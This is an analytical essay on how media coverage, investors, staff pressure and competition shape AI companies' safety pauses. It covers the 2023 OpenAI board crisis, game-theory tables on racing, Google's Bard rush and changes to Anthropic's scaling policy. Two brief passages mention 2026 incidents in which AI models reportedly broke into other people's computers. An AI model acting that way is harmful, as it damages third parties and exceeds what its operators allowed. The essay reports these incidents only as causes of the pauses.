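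Regulatory capture explains a proposed law better than it explains a pause, because a company that delays its own training imposes no cost on newcomers and gives them time to catch up. Sacks made a similar point in September when he argued that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, as the title of Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) suggests. Two months later, Anthropic slowed down without that permission. But Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as a plan for legislation, and *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. If Amodei had announced the delay by itself, critics of the plan would have had less reason to question the delay.

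Suspicion of the companies extends beyond opponents of regulation. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column by VandeHei and Allen and added that the companies might just want to block competitors. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*, supported regulation but opposed leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The EconoTimes article raised the opposite possibility to Sacks's, that a voluntary slowdown could help companies put off strict laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

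These suspicions hurt AI companies politically. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers increasingly saw AI company leaders as a liability, and the message in its headline was "please shut up". A company could take that advice and still pause its training, but without a public promise, outsiders could not tell whether it had kept to its plan.

### A pause as a sign of weakness

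Investors may care less about why a company paused than about what it loses. Yang warned in an article on OpenAI's August pause that the decision might affect the company's competitive pace and its plans to go public. A journalist can report this without doubting that the safety problem is real, but the framing still suggests that the company should get back to work, or at least give customers something new.

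In September, a week after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the company might launch a model to counter OpenAI's momentum since the release of GPT-6 Astra. A launch would not have broken any promise, since Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down and a finished model requires no further training. But the report suggests that worry about looking weak can influence when a company releases a model, even while its chief executive argues for caution.

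Evidence of weakness would include customers cancelling contracts or researchers leaving because of a pause. A fall in the share price would be weaker evidence, because investors may only expect these losses. Prices can also move for unrelated reasons, as the market reactions of 2026 showed.

A company cannot easily satisfy all its critics. If Anthropic launches a model to show that it is still competitive, people who thought its warnings were marketing will feel vindicated. If it waits for rivals to slow down with it, Sacks can ask why it does not slow down alone. If it does slow down alone, investors may worry that it is falling behind.

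### Companies can influence their coverage

People with an interest in press coverage help shape it. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Zingales summarises a 2008 study of Russia in which he, Alexander Dyck and Natalya Volchkova found that news coverage depended on lobbying by interested parties as well as on the story's newsworthiness. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Connected Social Media*, found that social media outlets connected to a company promoted favourable accounts of it and shifted attention to its long-term prospects. The effect was stronger when the company had more reason to stabilise its share price and when its managers were more worried about their careers.

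An AI company that pauses training has good reason to emphasize the long term, because the drawbacks of a pause come before the benefits. Its rivals have reason to emphasize the short term. If a director reads ten hostile articles about a delay, all ten may therefore be repeating the same rival's argument.

### When bad press changes a company

The business magazine *BusinessWeek* used to publish lists of America's worst boards. Joe, Louis and Robinson (2009) studied the effects of these lists in *Managers’ and Investors’ Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness*. Roush (2007) reports in *Business journalism forces boards to change* that 34 of the 50 companies on the 1996, 1997 and 2000 lists took visible steps to improve how they were run. Joe and colleagues found that the exposure eventually benefited shareholders. Individual investors reacted badly to it, while investment firms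 traded as if they expected the companies to reform.

Some of the 34 companies in 50 (68%) that reformed would have done so anyway, so that figure alone does not measure the influence of the press. If half of all similar companies reformed over the same period, the lists would account for only about 18 percentage points. The criticism also had an obvious remedy, because almost everyone thinks a weak board should become stronger, whereas people disagree about whether an AI company should be more or less cautious.

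The Russian study, which covered companies that mistreated their shareholders between 1999 and 2002, did more to isolate the effect of the press. The worst abuses attract more articles and also provoke more resistance, so a simple comparison would credit the press with reversals that would have happened without it. The researchers therefore used the investments of the Hermitage Fund. The fund sought press coverage of abuses, so companies in which it held shares could expect more articles for a reason other than the severity of the abuse.

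By this method, one more article in the *Financial Times* or *Wall Street Journal* raised the chance that a company would reverse an abuse by five percentage points. This is a large effect, since four extra articles would raise a 20% chance of reversal to 40% if the effects add up. But the estimate depends on the fund having influenced companies only through the press. If the fund also won reversals by pressuring managers directly, the estimate overstates the effect of press coverage.

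Zingales adds that coverage works only when a company has violated a widely accepted norm. A safety delay does not clearly violate one, so critics who only call it unwise may have little effect. Breaking a public promise does violate such a norm, so by this reasoning the press could do more to protect a cautious decision that a company has announced in precise terms than to overturn it.

The United States may be a partial exception, because many Americans believe that a company's main duty is to its shareholders. In *Cross-Country Variation in the Effectiveness of the Media's Corporate Governance Role*, Kim studied takeover bids that would have destroyed value for the bidder. Press coverage made companies more likely to abandon such bids in countries where people cared more about shareholder wealth or trusted each other more. Press freedom made no direct difference. Journalists who portray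 a delay as a waste of shareholders' money could therefore have more influence in America than elsewhere.

### What a damaging story contains

Hostile coverage can also influence directors by lowering the share price. *How the media influence investors' reactions to corporate misconduct* (Carberry, Engelen and van Essen, 2018) reports an event study of 345 acts of misconduct by companies in six European countries between 1995 and 2005. The number of articles made no difference to share prices, which surprised the researchers. Prices fell further when articles included an estimate of the harm, when authorities had opened a formal investigation, and when journalists blamed the company instead of individual employees.

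A safety delay is not misconduct, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that one article with a credible estimate of lost revenue could do more damage than a week of headlines about whether Anthropic has lost its nerve. The finding about blame may apply to the incidents that lead to pauses, in that investors may forgive a mistake by one research team more readily than evidence that the whole company is careless.

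*Media Tone and CEO Human Capital* cites a 2008 study by Core and colleagues in which press coverage had no apparent influence on chief executives' excess pay or on whether they later lost their jobs. This result is compatible with the other findings, because a board may reform its committees or change its strategy to answer critics while keeping the same chief executive on the same pay.

### Independent directors listen more

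The most relevant study of boards is *Burr under the saddle* (Bednar, Boivie and Prince, 2013), because it measured changes in how companies used their resources. The researchers followed 250 companies, chosen at random from the 2001 S&P 500, for several years. According to strategy+business' *A Helpful Prod from the Press Gallery*, they judged the tone of about 40,000 articles by their negative words and phrases. They excluded articles that mentioned more than four other organisations or did not name the company near the top. They also accounted for profits, lawsuits, analysts' downgrades and other troubles that might cause both bad press and a change of strategy.

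Companies with more negative coverage later changed their strategies more. The link was stronger at companies with more independent directors, meaning those without previous ties to the company. University of Illinois' *Research* gives a likely reason, which is that outsiders have less first-hand knowledge of the company and so rely more on what others say about it. The link was weaker when the share price was high. As with all studies of this kind, the researchers may have missed some trouble that reporters and directors both noticed, in which case the coverage did not cause the changes.

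Michael Bednar, one of the researchers, mentioned JetBlue as a possible example. The airline replaced its founder as chief executive after passengers spent hours stuck in planes on the ground. Other airlines had similar failures, but JetBlue received most of the bad publicity. Bednar also warned directors that paying too much attention to hostile coverage could bias their decisions, and that they would sometimes do better to ignore it.

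Independent directors could therefore make an AI company either more or less cautious. Outside directors have less to lose from a delay if they own no shares and owe nothing to the chief executive, so they may be more willing to impose one. But they also have less inside knowledge, which makes it harder to judge whether critics of the delay are right. OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Altman within five days in November 2023, although it faced much more than bad press.

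A board that sometimes gives in to criticism may still produce more caution than a board that never does. Suppose two boards each face ten dangerous situations. A board of insiders imposes two delays and keeps both. An independent board imposes six and abandons two under criticism. It still completes four delays, twice as many as the insiders.

The press can also push independent directors towards caution. Reports that a company's models have broken into other people's computers are bad publicity too, and the study by Bednar, Boivie and Prince gives no reason to think directors respond only to critics who want companies to move faster. The EconoTimes article suggested that the hacking incidents of 2026 may have forced AI companies to support a slowdown.

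Anthropic announced its delay when its shares were recovering, and they rose further afterwards, so its directors had good reason to ignore anyone who called the decision a mistake. The same criticism would be harder to dismiss during a long fall in the share price, even if the safety case for the delay had not changed.

Directors can spread these responses from one company to another. INSEAD Knowledge's *Boards Under the Influence* describes a study of large Canadian companies from 2004 to 2009, which compared coverage in two national newspapers with the adoption of 11 recommended practices, such as having an audit committee. Companies adopted more of them after either praise or criticism, and so did other companies that shared directors with them. Praise for one company's safety pause could encourage caution elsewhere in the same way. But American law generally forbids the same person from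 sitting on the boards of two competitors, so shared directors are more likely to carry the idea from an AI company to its customers or suppliers than to its rivals.

### Praise for pauses that change little

If companies respond to praise, they have a reason to look for the easiest way to earn it. *Watchdog or lapdog?* (Bednar, 2012) examined companies that made their boards appear more independent through largely symbolic changes. For example, a company might appoint a friend of the chief executive who meets the formal definition of an independent director. The changes protected managers' interests, yet the press responded favourably. Bednar argues that such coverage matters to a company's leaders because it may affect their pay and job security.

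This weakens the case for relying on journalists to police safety decisions. A reporter can easily confirm that a company has announced a delay, but finding out whether the delay made a model safer takes months and requires access that few reporters have. A company can therefore win praise for announcing a delay even if it puts off the expensive safety work or never does it.

Anthropic's waiting period shows how hard it is to tell a useful safety measure from a gesture. Amodei proposed that the law should require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days itself. Semblen reports that the broadcaster CNA pointed out the gap, and that Andrew Yoon of CivAI called even the longer waiting periods "too fast". The short trial may be a sensible way to learn how such a rule works, or it may be a gesture. Anthropic's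 actions during the 14 days, and its willingness to extend them, would show which it is.

The transfer of more than 100 employees to safety work is harder to dismiss as symbolic, because people who work on safety cannot spend the same hours building the next model. Nolan reports that the group included several senior leaders, and that Anthropic had already moved dozens of other technical staff indefinitely. A reporter could check the transfer by asking a year later how many of the more than 100 employees had gone back.

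To judge a training delay, readers most need to know when the company could otherwise have started. If its new data centre would not have been ready until January, the company would give up nothing by postponing a run from November to January. The announcement and the headlines would look the same as if it had made a real sacrifice.

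## The five-day reversal at OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By late the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were giving up their seats. The directors explained the dismissal differently from commentators, who have often described the episode as a victory for money over safety.

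### Was it a safety decision?

The board did not delay a model or restrict its use, so Altman's dismissal was not a cautionary decision in the strict sense. The directors could still have acted for safety reasons if they thought he was making OpenAI's work more dangerous. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity.

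TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quotes the board's public statement. The board said it removed Altman because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job. The statement did not mention a dangerous model.

Others at the company soon said that safety was not the reason for Altman's removal. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board's decision was not a response to malfeasance or OpenAI's safety practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed chief executive on Sunday, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the removal for OpenAI's new board. OpenAI never published a full report, but according to the summary it released in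 March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, and Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal".

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the four directors, gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had misinformed the directors about the company's few formal safety processes. On this account, safety mattered indirectly, because directors cannot supervise it if the chief executive misleads them.

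Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, confirmed in testimony at the trial in spring 2026 that he had spent at least a year thinking about removing Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he wrote a 52-page document for the board about what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that Altman's conduct did not advance any grand goal, including safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

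Other witnesses described similar problems. Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, cited complaints from senior staff, lies and resistance to oversight, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

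The closest thing to a concrete safety dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched that November. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Sutskever's document covered the matter, but when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him under oath in October 2025, he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had relied on what Murati told him.

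The timing also makes a sudden safety alarm a less likely cause of the dismissal. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before it, although press reports soon afterward linked it to a secret research breakthrough called Q*. He said he was waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left in 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six and the votes needed for a majority from five to four.

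All these witnesses had interests. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Altman was defending his reputation, and OpenAI's new board had already reinstated him when it received WilmerHale's findings. Sutskever's testimony is harder to dismiss, since he testified against Altman while owning about $7 billion of OpenAI. Overall, the evidence suggests that the directors acted because they did not trust Altman, and that they thought trust mattered partly because of safety.

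### From Friday to Tuesday

The board fired Altman on a video call at about noon Pacific time on Friday, minutes before announcing it publicly. Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, got about a minute's notice. Murati became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit that afternoon, and three senior researchers followed. When the Associated Press (2023) asked what Altman had not been candid about, a company spokesperson did not immediately reply.

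On Saturday several investors, including Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that the board was discussing his return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass.

Sutskever testified that the remaining directors also met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The talks ended almost at once. He recalled that the other directors were more supportive of the idea than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly called this false and denied having arranged the call.

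Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati wanted to rehire them. The board instead appointed Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and dozens of employees said they were leaving. Around midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

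Altman's return was far from certain during these days. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that he texted Murati to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it, including Sutskever. Before 8 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

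Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides announced a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would regain his board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### How much the press mattered

The coverage was enormous, and Altman's side worked to influence it. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that communications consultant Chris Lehane encouraged Altman to be active on social media, and that Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board.

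Sutskever, however, told the court that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend. Headlines can therefore have had little direct influence on his decision to switch sides, which broke up the majority that had dismissed Altman. The first resignations also came within hours, before reporters had worked out what had happened.

Much of the persuasion happened in private. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Calls like these would have reached staff even without press coverage.

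Publicity probably did more to help employees see what their colleagues would do. Many of them answered a post by Altman with heart emojis, a sign that they were ready to leave with him. Seeing hundreds of these could reassure an employee who feared being the only one to quit. But the company's 770 employees could also have learned this through internal messages, so the letter would probably have come without the press, perhaps a day or two later.

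### Investors and the employees' share sale

Investors in OpenAI's business could not vote the directors out, because the nonprofit controlled the business. But they could refuse further money, threaten to sue or offer Altman a new job. Several considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero.

The order of events suggests that this pressure was not enough by itself to bring Altman back. Investors were lobbying by Saturday, yet on Sunday night the board refused to reinstate him and hired Shear as chief executive. Without a staff revolt, the directors might have held out for weeks or months, but OpenAI could not have defied Microsoft forever because it needed Microsoft's computing power.

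Microsoft's most effective move was to offer OpenAI's employees jobs. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours the company had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. If so, the plan was ready before the staff letter appeared. According to Courthouse News, Nadella wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google.

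Employees also had money at stake. Shares in a private company have no public market, so staff can usually sell them only through a tender offer, in which an outside investor offers to buy shares from existing holders. Thrive Capital was about to lead one that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that valuation, a 0.001% stake was worth $860,000. The Information, another technology news site, reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk. The sale went ahead after he returned.

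The sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back quickly. It explains their willingness to leave less well, since anyone who moved to Microsoft would probably have missed it. Threatening to leave protected their money only if the board gave in before they left.

Even without a pending sale, staff would have owned shares that a collapse could make worthless, so much of the financial motive would have remained. The timing does not separate money from loyalty either, because the sale was pending the whole time. Comparing employees who had many shares to sell with those who had few would be difficult, because only about 25 people did not sign. Because OpenAI was growing fast, many signatories must have been recent hires with little to sell, so money from the sale cannot explain all the signatures.

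### The threat to leave

The staff letter came closest in time to the board's reversal. The directors had resisted investors all weekend, but they gave way less than two days after the letter appeared. In *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, Hemmadi (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he changed his position because he believed OpenAI "would be destroyed" if he did not back Altman's return. Hemmadi places the change after Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and most employees had threatened to quit.

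The employees' threat to leave and Microsoft's offer to hire them reinforced each other. Without a willing employer, the 745 people would have had to find jobs separately, and many would surely have stayed. Altman was considering a new company, and investors were interested, but a start-up would have needed months to obtain enough chips, which Microsoft already had. Microsoft's offer would have mattered much less if nobody except Altman and Brockman had wanted to accept it.

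Nobody knows how many employees would have left, and the directors had to decide without knowing. Signing a letter carries little risk when almost everyone else has signed, and some may have signed because they expected the board to give in.

The directors also disagreed about how bad a collapse would be. When executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. In principle she had a point, since a nonprofit set up to make AI safe might do more good by closing a dangerous company than by keeping it open. Sutskever testified that he could imagine agreeing with her in some extreme circumstances, but not in these. The threat of collapse would have had little power over a board willing to accept it, but too few of the directors were willing.

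Concern for safety was also a reason to sign the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, was among the signatories. Sarkari Forms, a website that carried an account of her testimony, reports that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. If she was right, upholding the dismissal could have left the same researchers building the same technology under weaker supervision.

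### Would an explanation have saved the board?

One view is that the directors lost because they never said in public what Altman had done. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers even in private, and called the handling of the affair "amateur city". The staff who signed the letter complained that the board had produced no written evidence despite many requests. Even Shear, the board's own choice of chief executive, did not treat its reasons as settled and promised to investigate the dismissal.

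Because the board stayed silent, other people defined the event. Employees who heard it called a "coup" had no specific explanation to weigh against that word. The board clearly had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but few people could judge whether it had used that right properly. Sutskever had wrongly expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

The directors did have Sutskever's 52 pages. He had sent them to the outside directors in a self-deleting document because he feared leaks, and had kept them from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions disappear. Most of the screenshots in the document came from Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, so publishing them would have exposed her. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

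The document was also weaker than its length suggests, because Sutskever had not spoken to several people whose experiences it described. He testified that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. If the board had published the document on Friday, Altman could have found witnesses to contradict parts of it by Saturday. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

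Perhaps no explanation could have outweighed the staff's power to leave. The best evidence for this is that Murati and Sutskever, who knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, both ended up wanting Altman back. But they changed sides only after colleagues began to resign, and a convincing explanation on Friday might have prevented those resignations. Altman also kept his job after Toner's account in 2024 and the testimony in 2026, although by then the company had been rebuilt around him.

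An explanation could have changed the outcome by persuading only part of the staff. If it had convinced 40% to stay, about 460 people would have gone to Microsoft and 310 would have remained, leaving OpenAI badly damaged but still operating. Sutskever might then have thought the damage bearable and not changed his vote.

The board's silence therefore probably made its defeat faster and more complete, but a statement alone would likely not have changed the result. The directors had not secured the support of the interim chief executive, senior researchers or Microsoft before they acted. They would have needed some of these allies on Friday, and could hardly have recruited them without first sharing the evidence, which would have risked the leak that Sutskever was trying to avoid.

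### OpenAI's board and structure since

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only one of the four to stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined the board. In March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review, Altman returned to the board along with three new directors: a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

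Campbell told the court that she had worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. During 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. It is unclear whether the old board would have kept the teams, but two of its members, Toner and McCauley, had already shown that they would overrule Altman.

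In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. People Matters reports that the change preserved the nonprofit's oversight and gave investors equity in the business, including a stake of about 27% for Microsoft, worth around $135 billion. By 2026, Microsoft owned 23.3% and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 22.5%. Employees and other investors owned the remaining 54.2%.

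The foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so a board could still dismiss Altman over investors' objections. The 2023 board used that same power but had no way to keep the company running afterwards. OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, nearly six times as many as in 2023, and no rival could hire them all in a weekend. But a rival might need only a few hundred of the leading researchers.

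### How a delay differs from a dismissal

A safety delay is much easier for employees to accept than the loss of a leader they admire. They keep their jobs, shares and boss, and some of them may have asked for the delay. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, their chief executives defended the decision, so employees who disliked it had no popular leader to follow out of the company.

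OpenAI was a private company in 2023, without a share price or a consensus forecast. Microsoft's shares fell nearly 3% after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and rose more than 2%, to a record, after Nadella hired him. Those movements reflect what investors thought was good for Microsoft, and are weak evidence of how they would treat an AI company that delayed a model.

The closest parallel to November 2023 would be a board imposing a long pause against the chief executive's wishes. The chief executive could again threaten to leave and take the staff along, and a competitor with enough chips could again offer to hire them. But the directors would have one advantage over the 2023 board, because researchers can test a model and decide for themselves whether it is dangerous, whereas OpenAI's employees had no way to check whether Altman had misled the board.

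## The fear of falling behind competitors

OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 partly because Microsoft was ready to hire their staff. A company that delays a model also risks losing customers to a rival, and it usually has to decide without knowing whether the rival will delay too. Talk of an AI race makes this risk look larger, because a company that pauses for six weeks then seems six weeks behind, even if no customer has noticed.

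### A game between two companies

A simple game shows how this fear can change a decision. Two AI companies each have a powerful new model, and each can wait for better safeguards or proceed. If both wait, each company is worth $20 billion. A company that proceeds loses an average of $4 billion to accidents and lawsuits. If only one company waits, it loses customers worth $8 billion. Its rival gains only $2 billion of that business, because the other customers go to smaller developers.

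| | The rival waits | The rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **The company waits** | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| **The company proceeds** | $18 billion | $16 billion |

The company does best by copying its rival. Economists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes: both companies wait, or both proceed. Luria's view that AI companies would either all race or all slow down fits this pattern well.

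The company has to choose before it knows what the rival will do. If it thinks there is a 75% chance that the rival will wait, waiting is worth $18 billion on average (75% of 20 plus 25% of 12) and proceeding is worth $17.5 billion. It therefore waits, but a change in either of two beliefs would reverse the decision.

| What the company believes | Value of waiting | Value of proceeding | Choice |
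|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance that the rival waits, and waiting alone costs $8 billion | $18.0 billion | $17.5 billion | Wait |
| 75% chance that the rival waits, and waiting alone costs $14 billion | $16.5 billion | $17.5 billion | Proceed |
| 60% chance that the rival waits, and waiting alone costs $8 billion | $16.8 billion | $17.2 billion | Proceed |

More generally, let p be the chance that the rival waits, D the expected cost of the danger, L the loss from waiting alone and G the gain from proceeding alone. Waiting is the better choice when

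p × (D − G) > (1 − p) × (L − D)

With the original numbers, p has to be above two-thirds. If waiting alone costs $14 billion, p has to be above five-sixths.

Reassurance stops working if G is larger than D. Suppose the company that proceeds alone gains $5 billion in customers instead of $2 billion. It is then worth $21 billion if the rival waits, so it prefers to proceed whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, and each ends up worth $16 billion instead of $20 billion. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the companies can escape it only if something changes the payoffs.

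The game counts only the companies' own losses. An accident could also hurt people who have no say in the decision, so a company's best choice may be bad for everyone else.

### What commentators can change

Commentators have the most influence over a company's estimate of how likely a rival is to hold back too. A report that the rival is secretly training a larger model lowers that estimate, and a report that the rival has stopped raises it. Commentators can also raise a company's estimate of how much it would lose by falling behind, and sometimes the loss itself, since customers who read that a company is falling behind may leave. They can reduce the gain from exploiting a rival's safety delay by shaming companies that do it.

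Market and media narratives can change what a company believes about D, but they can't change how dangerous its model is, improve a rival's model, or release a customer from a contract.

A false story can also come true. Suppose two companies both plan to wait, but each reads that the other is going ahead. Both then go ahead, and the stories look accurate in hindsight.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

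Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a release, and that executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

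Safety was probably not the only motive. A chatbot that answers questions directly might reduce clicks on search advertisements, which earn most of Google's money. Google also had a reputation for accuracy to protect. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was therefore moving more cautiously.

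By then ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks, and journalists were asking whether Google had fallen behind. *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January it described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI products. This is unusually direct evidence that a company lowered a safety standard because of a competitor.

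Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Rivals, as well as journalists, had an interest in describing these events as a race.

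On 8 February, Reuters reported that an advertisement for Bard showed the chatbot crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower, a loss of about $100 billion. Luria, who later commented on the slowdown of September 2026, told Reuters that Google had neglected to use AI in its search engine and had then rushed its announcement to catch up.

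That day's loss is often attributed to Google being late, but Luria also blamed the rush. It is impossible to tell from a single day's share price how much each contributed. Google also gave a presentation in Paris that day, which may have disappointed investors. The shares recovered in about two months.

Google did not quickly lose the customers it feared it would, and it kept roughly 90% of the search market throughout 2023. ChatGPT was a real competitor, with an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and Google may have kept its own users partly because it responded so fast. But Google changed its standards based on a forecast, before it had lost much business. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who tested Bard before its public launch had called it "a pathological liar".

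A year later, in February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people on 22 February, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% the following Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature to return within a couple of weeks, but Google brought it back about six months later, at first for paying users.

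Google paused the feature mostly because it was embarrassed, so the pause is only loosely comparable to a safety delay. Still, it lasted many times longer than planned, even though investors already considered Google behind. In terms of the game, L was small because Google had little to lose by keeping one feature switched off, and D was large because another batch of absurd pictures would have been humiliating.

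By December 2026 Google was one of the three leading AI developers, and its Gemini 4 competed with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commentators who thought it had missed its chance were wrong. But Google had enormous profits, its own chips and many leading researchers, so its recovery is weak evidence that a smaller company could survive being late.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

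Unlike Google, which had never publicly promised to withhold its chatbot, Anthropic (2023) made a written commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would pause training, delay releases or both whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in the effective computing power used to train it, and at least every three months. If a model came close to a danger level for which safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

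Anthropic said in advance that it would loosen the rules in its safety policy only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state heading recklessly for imminent global catastrophe. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

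Anthropic widened the exception to its safety commitment before it dropped the commitment itself. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that the second version of the policy, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, was still described in its own text as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

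| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause | No general duty to pause |
| A rival is less careful | Keep the rules, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards to match | Keep a basic set of safeguards and recommend stronger ones to the whole industry |
| When competitors' conduct requires a delay | Not applicable | Not applicable | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |

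Anthropic explained the last change as a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

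Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Its test results were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call them safe, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. The American government had also shown little interest in safety rules. Finally, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

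Competition does not explain all of this. A company with no rivals would still have had ambiguous tests and the same trouble with state hackers, but waiting for solutions would have hurt it much less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on rivals. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, he told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

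The new policy still contains a duty to delay, but it is hard to trigger. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

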